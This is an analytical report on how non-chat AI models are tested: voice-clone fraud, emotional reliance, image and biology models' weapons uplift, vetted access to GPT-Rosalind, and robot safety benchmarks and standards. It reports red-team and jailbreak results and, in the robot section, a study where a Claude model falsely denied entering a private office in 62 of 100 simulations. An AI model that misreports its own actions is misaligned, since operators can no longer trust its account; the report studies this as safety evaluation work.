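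Listening tests can measure how convincing voice clones are, but they should test separately whether listeners think a voice is human and whether they think it belongs to a particular person. The second matters more for fraud, so the listeners should include friends or relatives of the speaker, with everyone's consent. If half the clips are real, guessing gives 50% correct answers, and 400 independent judgements measure accuracy to within about five percentage points. Twenty people judging twenty clips each give a less precise estimate, because some people are better at the task than others.

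Even a careful listening test probably overstates how well people would detect cloned voices in real life, because its participants know that some of the voices are fake. A father who hears his daughter crying on the phone has no such warning. A telephone line also removes some of the high frequencies that might reveal a clone. Companies should play the clips at telephone quality and, in one version of the test, wait until afterwards to tell participants that some voices might have been fake, with approval from an ethics board.

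A voice model can be used for fraud without cloning anyone's voice, because a caller who claims to be from the bank only has to sound calm and competent, as any good voice model does. OpenAI designed the developer version of GPT-Live-1 to support telephone calls. At five cents a minute, a thousand three-minute calls would cost $150, plus charges for the telephone service and the background model, which is far less than a human call centre would cost.

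A filter that judges one sentence at a time is poorly suited to catching fraudulent calls, because "can you confirm your date of birth?" is part of many honest calls. Testers should run complete fraudulent calls, with staff playing the victims, alongside honest ones from banks and clinics, so that the filter has to tell them apart by the whole conversation. The company can also look for patterns across an account, such as hundreds of similar calls to people who hang up or object. The GPT-Live red teamers covered scams and manipulation, but OpenAI's published scores have no separate category for them.

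In 2024, OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's speech was. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states without close Senate races and measured how far audio clips and live conversations changed their hypothetical party preferences. The AI clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by people, and AI conversations had 65% of the effect of human ones. A week later, the effects were under one percentage point. OpenAI rated the risk from voice as low, although text narrowly reached medium. These results are weak evidence about fraud, where the listener may be frightened and has minutes to decide. GPT-4o is also two years old and spoke less naturally than GPT-Live. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion at the time, but persuasion isn't one of the three categories against which OpenAI assessed GPT-Live.

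### Accents and languages

OpenAI tested GPT-4o with 27 English voices from speakers in many countries and compared the results with those for three of its standard voices. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, the model did slightly worse with the more varied voices, but the difference was not significant. OpenAI found no variation in safety behaviour. This is encouraging, but Voice Engine generated the recordings by imitating the 27 speakers, and a synthesiser may smooth out some features that make a strong accent hard to understand.

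An average across all the voices could also hide a problem with one of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in safe answers from 95% to 90% for a single accent, a tester needs about 430 prompts in that accent and as many in the comparison voice. Real speakers can't easily record that many. A sensible compromise is to use synthetic voices for the large test and have a few real speakers repeat part of it. If the two sets of results differ, the synthetic voices aren't a good enough substitute for real ones.

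Each language needs separate tests because the filters may work less well in some, as the unnecessary disconnections with GPT-4o suggest. OpenAI warns that GPT-Live may have a foreign accent or gaps in fluency in some languages, and has optimised it for some of the most popular ones. OpenAI publishes no safety scores by language. A company with a limited budget could start with languages that have many users and poor transcription, since most text-based checks depend on the transcript.

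### Emotional reliance

Before releasing GPT-4o's voice, OpenAI noticed signs of attachment in some early testers, who said things such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI considered these cases harmless but worth studying over longer periods. It suggested that talking to an AI could help lonely people but could also reduce their need for human company. It also suggested that users might get into the habit of interrupting people, because the model always lets them interrupt.

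The GPT-Live scores cover only part of this concern. In an addendum to its GPT-5 card, OpenAI says its emotional reliance test for text models checks whether replies break its rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. If the voice test works the same way, a score of 0.82 means that 18% of the replies in difficult conversations broke those rules, not that 18% of users became dependent. A user could also grow attached to a model that never breaks a rule, because it is patient and always available.

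Tests before release can't easily settle this, since dependence takes time to develop. In its account of GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguishes tests on very long, near-worst-case conversations from measurements in live use. The live measurements can show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour is changing. For GPT-Live, OpenAI has promised to monitor emotional reliance over the longer term. It hasn't yet published a rate for voice, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the possible decline in July affected real users.

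The features that make a voice model pleasant may also make this problem worse. Before the launch, OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with AVM in matched conversations of five to ten minutes, and they strongly preferred GPT-Live. Such a test rewards warmth and natural timing, but conversations that short can't show whether someone starts talking to the model instead of calling a friend.

A better study would randomly assign willing adults to use a model through text, a plain voice or a warmer voice for several weeks. Researchers would record how long each person used the model and ask about loneliness, time spent with other people and how they felt when they had to stop. Random assignment matters because lonely people may choose voice more often, so comparing people who chose voice with those who chose text could make voice look harmful even if it had no effect. Researchers should also look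 separately at the heaviest users, because a small group could become seriously dependent without changing the average much.

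## Testing whether a non-chat model could help cause mass harm

Abusive images and cloned voices usually harm one person or a few people at a time. Companies use frontier safety frameworks to look for rarer dangers that could affect thousands at once. The dangers are that a model could help with biological or chemical weapons or serious cyberattacks, or could automate AI research, which might bring more dangerous models sooner. In biology, OpenAI's "High" level is roughly the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice.

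An image model could help someone cause mass harm by producing a poster with labelled diagrams. In its safety report on GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI (2025) listed the ability to draw text and instructional diagrams as a source of risk, although the launch did not trigger additional steps under the Preparedness Framework. A biological design model could produce a dangerous DNA or protein sequence, which contains no words for a text filter to check.

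### Two tests of image models

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts asking for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert checked the results and found that a limited number were accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it would use for a model rated High in biology. It also wrote an image version of its biological safety policy for its monitor to apply.

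OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images in this risk category. It reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text filters, but gives neither figure. That is enough images to measure recall well. If the monitor caught 95% of them, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points. Precision also depends on how the monitor treats harmless images, so if all 772 were harmful, OpenAI must have measured precision on other images that it doesn't describe. Precision matters most to people like biology teachers, who may want a diagram of how a toxin affects the nerves.

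OpenAI changed the method for Images 2.5. It gave the image model existing language-model tests and prompted it to draw a picture containing both its reasoning and its final answer. OpenAI graded only the answer, using the same criteria as for a text model. Both versions of Images 2.5 fell below the High threshold in biology, but OpenAI kept the High safeguards.

This doesn't show that Images 2.5 is less dangerous than Images 2.0. OpenAI reports no results for the older model on the new test, and no expert review of the newer model's infographics. OpenAI also lists more accurate infographics among the improvements in Images 2.5, so it is probably at least as good at drawing the kind of picture that worried the expert in April.

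The two methods measure different things. The expert looked at the kind of picture a malicious user would want, including whatever the diagrams add to the words. But one expert's opinion is hard to repeat, and OpenAI doesn't say how many pictures the expert saw or whether a novice could have found the same information in a textbook. The newer test is repeatable, and its scores can be compared with those of text models. However, a model could do badly on exam questions and still draw a clear diagram of something a user describes.

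### Weak knowledge or weak lettering

A wrong answer in the newer test can have at least three causes. The model may lack the relevant knowledge, it may have the knowledge but too little room in the picture to work out the answer, or it may work out the right answer but draw it illegibly. OpenAI publishes no scores for the test and reports no check that would distinguish these causes.

Lettering mistakes could lower a model's score a lot on long answers. If a model draws each word correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, a 50-word answer will be error-free only about 61% of the time. A sensible grader would forgive most spelling mistakes, but not a wrong number or name. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to draw one letter, so lettering should hardly affect the score. OpenAI uses both kinds of question to test its text models in biology, but it doesn't say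 which kinds it adapted for Images 2.5.

A simple control would be to give the model the correct answers and ask it to draw them. Suppose graders accept 80% of these copies, and the model scores 56% when it has to find the answers itself. If its lettering is equally good in both cases, it found the right answer about 70% of the time. The company could also have people read the drawn reasoning to see whether it was partly correct when graders rejected the answer.

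Illegible instructions don't help anyone, so a low score is fair for the model on the day of the test, whatever the cause. But a user can ask for the picture again, or paste it into a chat model and ask for a clean copy. Lettering also improves quickly between versions. If weak lettering kept the score down, the next version could cross the threshold with no gain in biological knowledge.

OpenAI describes its decision to keep the safeguards as precautionary and doesn't explain it further. A good reason for it is that a text model in ChatGPT can write the content and pass it to the image model to draw. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in both biology and cybersecurity. An image model that receives its content from such a model has to render text well but doesn't need to know any biology. The text model's own safeguards should stop a dangerous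 request first, but the image monitor gives OpenAI a second chance to catch it.

The precaution also adds relatively little burden, since OpenAI had already built the monitor for Images 2.0. According to the July 2025 system card for *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI had also applied High safeguards in biology to that model without definitive evidence that it could help a novice. The main drawback for Images 2.5 is that the monitor blocks some harmless scientific pictures, and OpenAI hasn't published how many.

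### Cyber risk

In April, OpenAI set aside cyber risk and AI self-improvement without running a test like the one for biology. It argued that image models can't create and run code in a way that would let someone scale up attacks or automate AI research. In September, it used that argument only for self-improvement and tested Images 2.5 on cyber tasks with the drawn-answer method. Both versions fell below the High threshold.

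The April argument was reasonable for a model working alone, but the September test was still worth running because another program can read code out of a picture. For tasks that require code, at least, the September result depends even more than the biology result on how accurately the model draws text. A short program of 1,200 characters, drawn with 99.9% accuracy per character, would be error-free only about 30% of the time. A single wrong character can stop a program from running, although a chat model could often fix the error in seconds.

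Even so, image models probably add very little to cyber risk, because anyone who can use one can usually also use a chat model that writes better code. The main risk would be that a user gets code from the image generator after the text filters have blocked it. A company could test for that by sending the same prohibited requests to both the chat model and the image generator.

### How biological design models work

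Biological design models learn from large public collections of natural sequences and structures. A protein language model is trained to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of proteins, and in the process it learns patterns in which combinations fold and function. Evo 2 is trained in a similar way on DNA and, with 40 billion parameters, is one of the largest models in the field. Other models work with three-dimensional shapes. RFdiffusion, for example, starts from a random arrangement and refines it step by step into a protein shape that should fit a chosen target. A second model then proposes a sequence that should fold into that shape.

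Some biology models analyze sequences but don't generate new ones. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, describes AlphaGenome as the strongest recent model of this type. It analyzes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how they affect gene activity.

A skilled biologist can use sequences from these models to start with better candidates and run fewer failed experiments, but a novice can do very little with them. In 2025, researchers used AI to generate thousands of genomes for a virus that infects only bacteria, chose nearly 300 to make, and found 16 that worked. Designing these by hand would have been very difficult, but about 95% of those made still failed, and it took a specialist laboratory to find out which ones worked.

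Evaluators of a sequence model need to know how much further an expert can get with the model than without it. Tests designed for chat models don't fit because they mostly measure whether a model can explain something to a person who doesn't know it, and whether it refuses when it should. A sequence model doesn't explain things and usually has no way of refusing.

### Measuring what a model adds for experts

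Testers usually compare the model with the tools that experts already have. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes two tests of this kind. GPT-Rosalind is a line of reasoning models for the life sciences that can discuss a problem in words but also work directly with sequences and specialist software.

In the first test, the model receives five very similar proteins designed to bind to the same spot on a target. A widely used prediction program rates all five as likely to bind, but laboratory results show that only one does. The model has to identify that one, and isn't told that only one binds. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time, and OpenAI treats 50% as the level of concern. Because existing software can't easily tell the five apart, a high score would mean that the model has information that the software lacks.

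OpenAI sets the level at 50% because biological projects have many steps and errors compound. A five-step project succeeds about 3% of the time if each step works half the time, and about 59% of the time if each step works 90% of the time. A model that improves one step may therefore make little difference if the others remain hard.

In the second test, the model designs DNA sequences meant to bind strongly to 11 proteins that control genes, with 50 attempts for each protein. OpenAI compares the model's designs with those from Ledidi, a free design program, and treats winning 80% of the comparisons as a sign of significant ability. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short of that threshold. This result is useful because a model that can't beat free software gives an expert no new design ability on that task.

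However, other prediction models scored the DNA designs, and those models can be wrong about sequences unlike their training data. Making the designs and testing them in a laboratory would be more convincing, but slower and more expensive. Both tests also use ordinary proteins in place of dangerous ones, which is the responsible choice but leaves some doubt about whether the results would apply to dangerous proteins.

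OpenAI has since changed its tests. The contents of its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) no longer include these two tests, and list four new ones that mostly concern what a given sequence does. One is about the virus shells that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The new tests may be more relevant, but the change makes it harder to tell whether the new model designs proteins or DNA better than the old one.

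Evaluators now apply similar tests to general models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model has to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Those results can't have been in the training data, which is a strength, but 21 is too few to show a modest improvement between models. In another test, the model has to invent new methods for prediction tasks in biology, and evaluators score accuracy and novelty separately.

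### Evo 2 and withheld data

The Arc Institute's main safeguard for Evo 2 was withholding virus data from training. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was also trained on filtered data. Developers can check whether filtering worked by comparing the model's predictions for the withheld group with its predictions for other groups. If the model does no better than chance on the withheld group, the filtering probably worked, at least for the model as released.

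Epoch AI warns in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* that the protection from withholding data may not last once a model's weights are public. Withholding data also makes the model less useful to researchers who work on vaccines and antiviral drugs, because the withheld viruses include those that cause human disease.

### How many biological models have safeguards

Evo 2 is unusual in having any safeguard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, collected 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024, including frontier chat models. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard. The share was 95% among frontier chat models but 1.4%, or about 17 models, among the rest. Most of those 17 had some kind of safety training after the main training, and about six were trained on filtered data. Only one had checks on requests or outputs during use.

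Testing was equally rare. Only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 2.3% had been tested for whether they could do something dangerous. Most of the models in each group were frontier chat models, but Evo 2 also had both a risk assessment and a test.

These percentages make the field look more careless than it probably is. Many of the models predict things like how well a drug will dissolve and may not need a safeguard. The share of risky models with safeguards would be more useful, but Epoch AI doesn't report it. Epoch AI used AI to extract most of the information from published papers. Its staff checked every model that appeared to have a safeguard, but not every model that appeared to have none, so they may have missed a few safeguards. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity, commissioned the study.

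The figures still show that there is little evidence. Even if 90% of the biology-specific models were harmless, more than a hundred would remain, and only about 17 have any documented protection. Universities built most of the models, and a typical university group has no safety team. About one in five models in the collection is an adapted version of an earlier one, and 58 of these are based on the ESM-2 family of protein models. Carefully testing a few widely used base models would therefore be an efficient way to learn about many others, although developers who add new data would still have to test their own versions.

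### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks protect against misuse of any model, including one already downloaded, without restricting what researchers can do on a computer. They work best if all suppliers take part. Comparing orders with known sequences becomes less reliable as models design proteins unlike anything in nature, so suppliers will increasingly need to predict what a sequence does.

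Evaluators also test whether AI models would help someone get around this screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that every version of OpenAI's flagship model that had its normal safeguards refused all such requests.

### Restricted access to GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI trained version 5.5 of GPT-Rosalind to answer sophisticated biology questions that its ordinary models might refuse, while still refusing requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology, below the "Critical" level. Unlike OpenAI's flagship models, it has no automated monitor that blocks dangerous answers as the model writes them.

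The main safeguard is that OpenAI chooses who can use the model. An organisation has to show that it does legitimate research, has proper oversight and can keep its accounts secure. It must also limit access to staff who need it and guard against misuse by its own employees. OpenAI monitors use afterwards and can withdraw access. This spares professionals who work on diseases the constant false blocks that a strict filter would cause. But if OpenAI approves the wrong organisation, or someone steals an approved user's password, there is no live filter to block misuse, only the model's training to refuse and OpenAI's later review.

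OpenAI has steadily widened access to GPT-Rosalind. Its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first version on 16 April. On 29 May, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended access to vetted developers and American government partners working on biological defence. Eligible organisations anywhere could apply from 11 September, and in October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* offered sponsored access to university laboratories. Each step makes the model more useful to science but also adds applicants to check. A company could test its vetting by having outsiders submit fictitious applications and counting how many it approves.

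Restricting a specialist model doesn't necessarily restrict the most worrying knowledge. OpenAI didn't train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology, and it did worse on virology and biological-threat tests than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model allowed roughly ten times as much computation per answer.

### General models that design proteins

By November 2026, general models could also do some of the work of biological design models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models designed protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the designs succeeded less often than those of specialised models in laboratory tests OpenAI conducted with the protein company Onava.

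| Task | Tested in the laboratory | Bound to the target |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The first task was the hardest because the model had to invent a shape, while the other two involved changing proteins that already worked. Specialist models supplied the sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and chose which candidates to test, so the 10.9% is a result for the combination of models. The original paper on RFdiffusion reported 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is better. In a computer-based comparison, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, while 43.7% of a newer internal OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of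 RFdiffusion's.

These are useful medical abilities and don't show that the models could design anything dangerous. But they do mean that a company testing a chat model's abilities in biology now needs to test what the model can design, and what it can do with other people's design tools, as well as asking it questions. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, has a test in which a chat model uses specialist biology software to carry out a protein-design project. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model released in June already did very well on tasks of this kind.

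SecureBio also measures whether a model can rebuild a published biology tool from the papers about it. A test version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks. A score above 100% presumably means that the model's copy worked better than the original. If a model can do this, keeping a specialist tool's weights private gives less protection than it used to, provided the paper is detailed enough and the training data are public.

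The change could also bring more biology work under some kind of supervision, if biologists moved to general models that run on a company's servers. These models come with refusals, filters and account checks, which most specialist models lack. That advantage would disappear if downloadable general models could design proteins equally well.

### The debate over open biological models

Openness is normal in this field. In Epoch AI's collection, 58% of the models came with public code for running them, 46% with public training data and 23% with downloadable weights, while 3.8% were available only through an API. Biologists who value openness say that others can check a result only if they can run the model themselves. Laboratories also adapt models to their own problems and may need to keep unpublished or medical data on their own computers. A small university group, especially in a poorer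 country, could struggle to pass a company's vetting even if its work is legitimate.

They also doubt that the models add much risk. Someone who wanted to do harm would still need laboratory skills, equipment and time, and dangerous organisms already exist in nature. The high failure rates in the experiments above support this view. Restrictions may also be easy to get around. Most biology models are small by current standards, so a competent group could train its own if the data were available, and a ban on sharing models would mainly slow down people who obey it.

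Supporters of managed access, in which a developer checks users before letting them use a model, reply that releasing weights is irreversible. A model that looks harmless today may become more useful to an attacker when better laboratory robots or AI agents can supply skills the attacker lacks. SecureBio's results somewhat support this argument, since chat models can already operate and rebuild specialist tools. Even a small chance of an epidemic could outweigh great inconvenience to researchers.

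The disagreement is mostly about how much a particular model adds to what an expert could already do, and how long a restriction would delay someone determined to get round it. Very few developers have measured what their models add, and the delay probably varies a lot between models. A general rule for or against openness therefore seems premature.

It makes sense to decide how openly to release a model based on its type. A model that predicts how a drug dissolves can be open without much discussion. The case for managed access is strongest for the small group of models that were trained on data about human viruses or that can design or improve parts of them. Before releasing the weights of such a model, a developer should compare it with free tools on harmless stand-in tasks and have outside biosecurity experts review the results. If the model adds nothing new, the developer can publish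 it. If it adds a lot, the developer can start with vetted users and open it later.

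## Testing models that control robots

A robot model's output becomes movement within a fraction of a second, sometimes with a person in the way, whereas a harmful protein design can't hurt anyone until a laboratory makes it. Testers therefore have to examine the robot as well as the model. Engineers were testing dangerous machines long before language models were used to control them.

### From camera image to movement

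Google's robots divide the work between two models. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), takes in text, pictures, video and sound but produces only text. It breaks an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps and calls other software, such as an action model or the robot's own navigation program, to carry out each one (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). Meanwhile, ER 2 monitors the video feed to check whether the step has worked.

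The action model moves the joints. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the card for a small action model that runs on the robot itself, lists the model's inputs as the instruction, camera images and numbers describing the position of the robot's body. The output is also numbers. In most action models, these are a short series of target positions for the joints and grippers. Conventional control software, which runs much faster than the model, turns each target into motor power. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

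When a reasoning model breaks a harmful request into steps for an action model, each step can look harmless. If someone asks a robot to put drain cleaner in a colleague's tea, the reasoning model has the whole plan, but the action model may receive only "pick up the bottle" and "tip it over the cup". Google DeepMind points out that a model that produces only movements carries little of the usual risk of harmful text, but such a model also gives a text filter no output to check and can't refuse in words.

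### Refusal, danger and force

Testers have to check whether the system refuses harmful instructions, whether it notices physical dangers that nobody mentioned, such as a hot pan or a child in the way, and whether the machine stays within safe force and speed limits whatever commands the model sends. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a robot that refuses every request to hurt someone can still swing a pan into a child it didn't detect, and force limits don't stop a robot from handing a toddler a knife.

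Refusal tests for robots resemble those for chat models, but they should cover the whole system and include harmful tasks split into steps that each look harmless. They should also include many harmless requests that involve knives or bleach, because a robot that refuses ordinary tasks such as slicing bread is no use in a kitchen.

Testers can check whether the system notices danger by giving it the same instruction in the same scene with and without a hazard, first in simulation and then with a real robot and a dummy. They should count needless stops as well as missed dangers.

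Engineers can run the force and speed test without the model, using a simple program that sends the worst possible commands, such as full speed towards the dummy with the arm at full stretch. They measure the robot's speed, stopping distance and force on contact. If the limits hold, the result remains valid for later versions of the model, as long as the robot, its tools and its safety settings stay the same.

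### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind tests judgement about physical danger with a family of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* introduced the first, with 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. It drew partly on hospital injury reports, which should help it cover ordinary accidents that researchers might not think of. The paper also describes a way to generate "constitutions", written rules that steer a robot's behaviour. The best alignment rate was 84.3%, presumably the share of cases in which the model's judgement matched the desired one. If so, the model was wrong in about one case in six, though a wrong answer in the test would not necessarily mean an accident in practice.

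Still pictures and written questions can't test whether a model notices danger in time. The second version, described in *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, adds realistic videos of scenes that turn from safe to unsafe and tests whether models would step in. It also covers limits specific to one robot, which the developer supplies as instructions. For example, an instruction might forbid lifting anything heavier than the gripper can hold.

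Google introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 for reasoning models that direct an action model. According to Parada, it tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed in November. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes those in this test as unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks.

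The table shows what Google has reported in its model cards and announcements for its 2026 robot models.

| Model | What Google tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 (April) | Obeying physical safety limits, spotting hazards around people | Substantially better than earlier versions at obeying limits |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July) | Obeying safety limits, detecting people nearby | Better than ER 1.6 and other companies' models |
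| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (reported in November) | Resisting jailbreaks | 82% |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (July) | Collision rates, quality of movement, unfamiliar situations | No figures |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 (November) | Finishing tasks safely around obstacles and near people | Up 33% and 43% |

Google DeepMind's model cards *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (2026) and *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) refer readers to charts in the launch announcements. The ER 2 card adds that the model complies with Google's content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the chat model it is built on. That is useful evidence about what ER 2 will write, but hardly any about what a robot will do when ER 2 directs it.

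The November figures for Gemini Robotics 2.5 concern actual tasks, so they are more relevant than answers to questions. But Parada presented them as improvements, without a public test protocol. If robots near people had previously finished half their tasks safely, a 43% relative rise would bring that to about 72%, while a rise of 43 percentage points would bring it to 93%. A "safe completion" rate also doesn't distinguish a robot that freezes whenever someone walks past from one that hits the person. Google should report collisions separately, with the force of each one.

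Google also announced 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for ER 2. EconoTimes noted that Google did not identify the 99.5% as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. Google described Argon as a simulation engine that sped up the development of Gemini Robotics 2.5, and Argon does not move the robot itself. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz, an ER model kept track of the work and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the hands and arms of a humanoid robot. ER 2's 82% is probably the more relevant figure for assessing that robot.

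The trial's 96% success rate measures the robot's ability to pick and pack parts. A dropped bracket and an arm swinging into the wrong place would count equally as failures.

Detecting people is the most practical of these safety features. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this behaviour is not a guaranteed, safety-rated system. It describes safety as several imperfect layers, like slices of Swiss cheese, covering the model's judgement, the physical machine and how people operate it.

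ER 2's results on timing show why the caution is necessary. It identified the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, correctly 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size would mean pouring roughly 50 millilitres too much or too little from a jug that pours 50 millilitres a second. It placed frames in the correct one of five stages of progress through a task 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing.

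Whole-body movement is another gap. According to the On-Device 2 card, Google tested the model mainly on standing two-armed robots, and risks from moving or whole-body robots are out of scope. Gemini Robotics 2, released the same day, can make robots walk and crouch, but Google DeepMind's index of model cards had no card for it or for version 2.5 in late November.

### Tests of language models driving robots

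General language models can now operate robots too, but how well they do so depends heavily on how they are connected to the robot. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the purpose. Newer models were substantially better at adjusting their strategies and turning visual input into suitable actions.

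These findings are about ability, not safety. A more able model could be less dangerous because it is less likely to drop a hot pan, or more dangerous because it is better at carrying out harmful instructions. Refusal tests become more important as models improve, because the models are less likely to fail at harmful tasks they attempt.

RoboHarm, a benchmark published by Robocurve in September 2026, tested refusal on real two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Robocurve repeatedly gave three models the same five deliberately hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused the task every time, and the models refused only twice in the other 280 trials.

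One of the three models, MolmoAct2, is built for robot control and may have no way to refuse in words. Even if all 22 refusals came from the two general models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, those two would have refused only 11% of the time. A tester also needs to know how often the arms succeeded in doing the harmful task, which the refusal count doesn't show. The results support Popular AI's conclusion that refusals are a weak safety barrier and that the machine needs limits of its own.

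A robot can also do harm when nobody asks it to. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in the written hypotheticals, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5, the smallest current Claude model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Better refusal training would do little to prevent harm caused by a model misunderstanding who is in the room.

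In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. An operator investigating an accident therefore can't rely on the robot's own account and needs separate recordings from its cameras and joints.

The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, chose the scenarios to bring out failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often a household robot would do this. The comparison with text is more informative because both tests used the same situations. It is the clearest evidence so far that a company shouldn't reuse a chat model's safety results when that model starts to control a robot.

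### What machine-safety standards cover

Factories have used powerful robots near people for decades, and detailed standards cover the practice. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. It requires the company that installs a robot to list the hazards the robot poses with its particular tool, task and workplace, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The company then removes hazards by design where possible and adds fences, sensors and emergency stops for the rest.

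Where people and robots share a space, the standards offer two main methods. One limits the force and pressure of any contact, with different limits for different parts of the body. The other keeps a minimum distance, slowing or stopping the robot as someone approaches. In simplified form, the distance is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b*

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the time the system takes to react, *t*ₛ the time the robot takes to stop and *b* the distance it travels while braking. The full formula adds allowances for reach and measurement error.

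Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot arm moving at 1 metre a second. The arm needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. With a dedicated sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the minimum distance is about 0.9 metres. If the arm relies instead on a reasoning model that takes one second to detect the person, the minimum distance is about 3.2 metres, which is more than the width of many kitchens.

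The standards also cover the reliability of the safety functions. For industrial robots, a common requirement is "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate this rate for a sensor and a relay because they know how each part fails and what the circuit does when one fails.

This approach works less well for a learned controller, which can choose a dangerous movement even when every part is working perfectly. Nobody can list its possible behaviours in advance, and a differently worded instruction or an unusual shadow may change what it does. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that it causes less than one dangerous failure per million hours, testers would have to run it for about 3 million hours without one. That would take a fleet of 1,000 robots about four months, running day and night, and testing would have to start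 again for each new version of the model. Google replaced Gemini Robotics 2 after fifteen weeks, less time than the test would take.

Adaptable models also strain hazard assessment, which applies to one robot doing known work. Reichwein (2026), in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, argues that last year's overhaul of the safety framework moved in the opposite direction from general-purpose robot models. He has a commercial interest because he runs an AI company, AI², but the tension is real. Google advertises that On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. In Google's own tests on two unfamiliar robots, the adapted model succeeded in 53.3% of attempts on one and 75.6% on the other.

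The usual answer is to keep the learned model out of the safety function. A separate, conventional controller enforces the limits on speed, force and distance, and overrides any command that would break them. The standards can then apply much as before, because the certified part is still predictable. Google DeepMind recommends a version of this for On-Device 2, with a reasoning model to judge instructions, low-level controllers to prevent collisions and limit force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The ER 2 card goes further by telling users not to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Taken literally, this instruction rules out most jobs for a strong robot near people, unless other safeguards make a malfunction harmless.

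However, a conventional controller has no information about what the robot is holding. Force limits designed for a blunt gripper don't make a knife safe, and a slow, gentle arm can still pour boiling water over someone. Protection against these hazards depends on the model's judgement, which is the part of the system with the weakest test results, or on simpler precautions such as keeping knives and kettles out of the robot's reach. Walking robots are also harder to stop safely, because cutting the power, the traditional way to make a machine safe, can make a humanoid fall on someone nearby. Testers should therefore trigger the emergency stop mid-step, on stairs and while the robot is carrying a load, and measure where the robot lands.

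## Marking AI-made media and testing the marks

A picture or recording can circulate for years among people who don't know that a model made it, so companies add provenance marks, which show where media came from. The two main kinds are signed metadata, stored in the file alongside the picture or sound, and hidden watermarks, which are tiny changes to the picture or sound itself.

### Signed metadata

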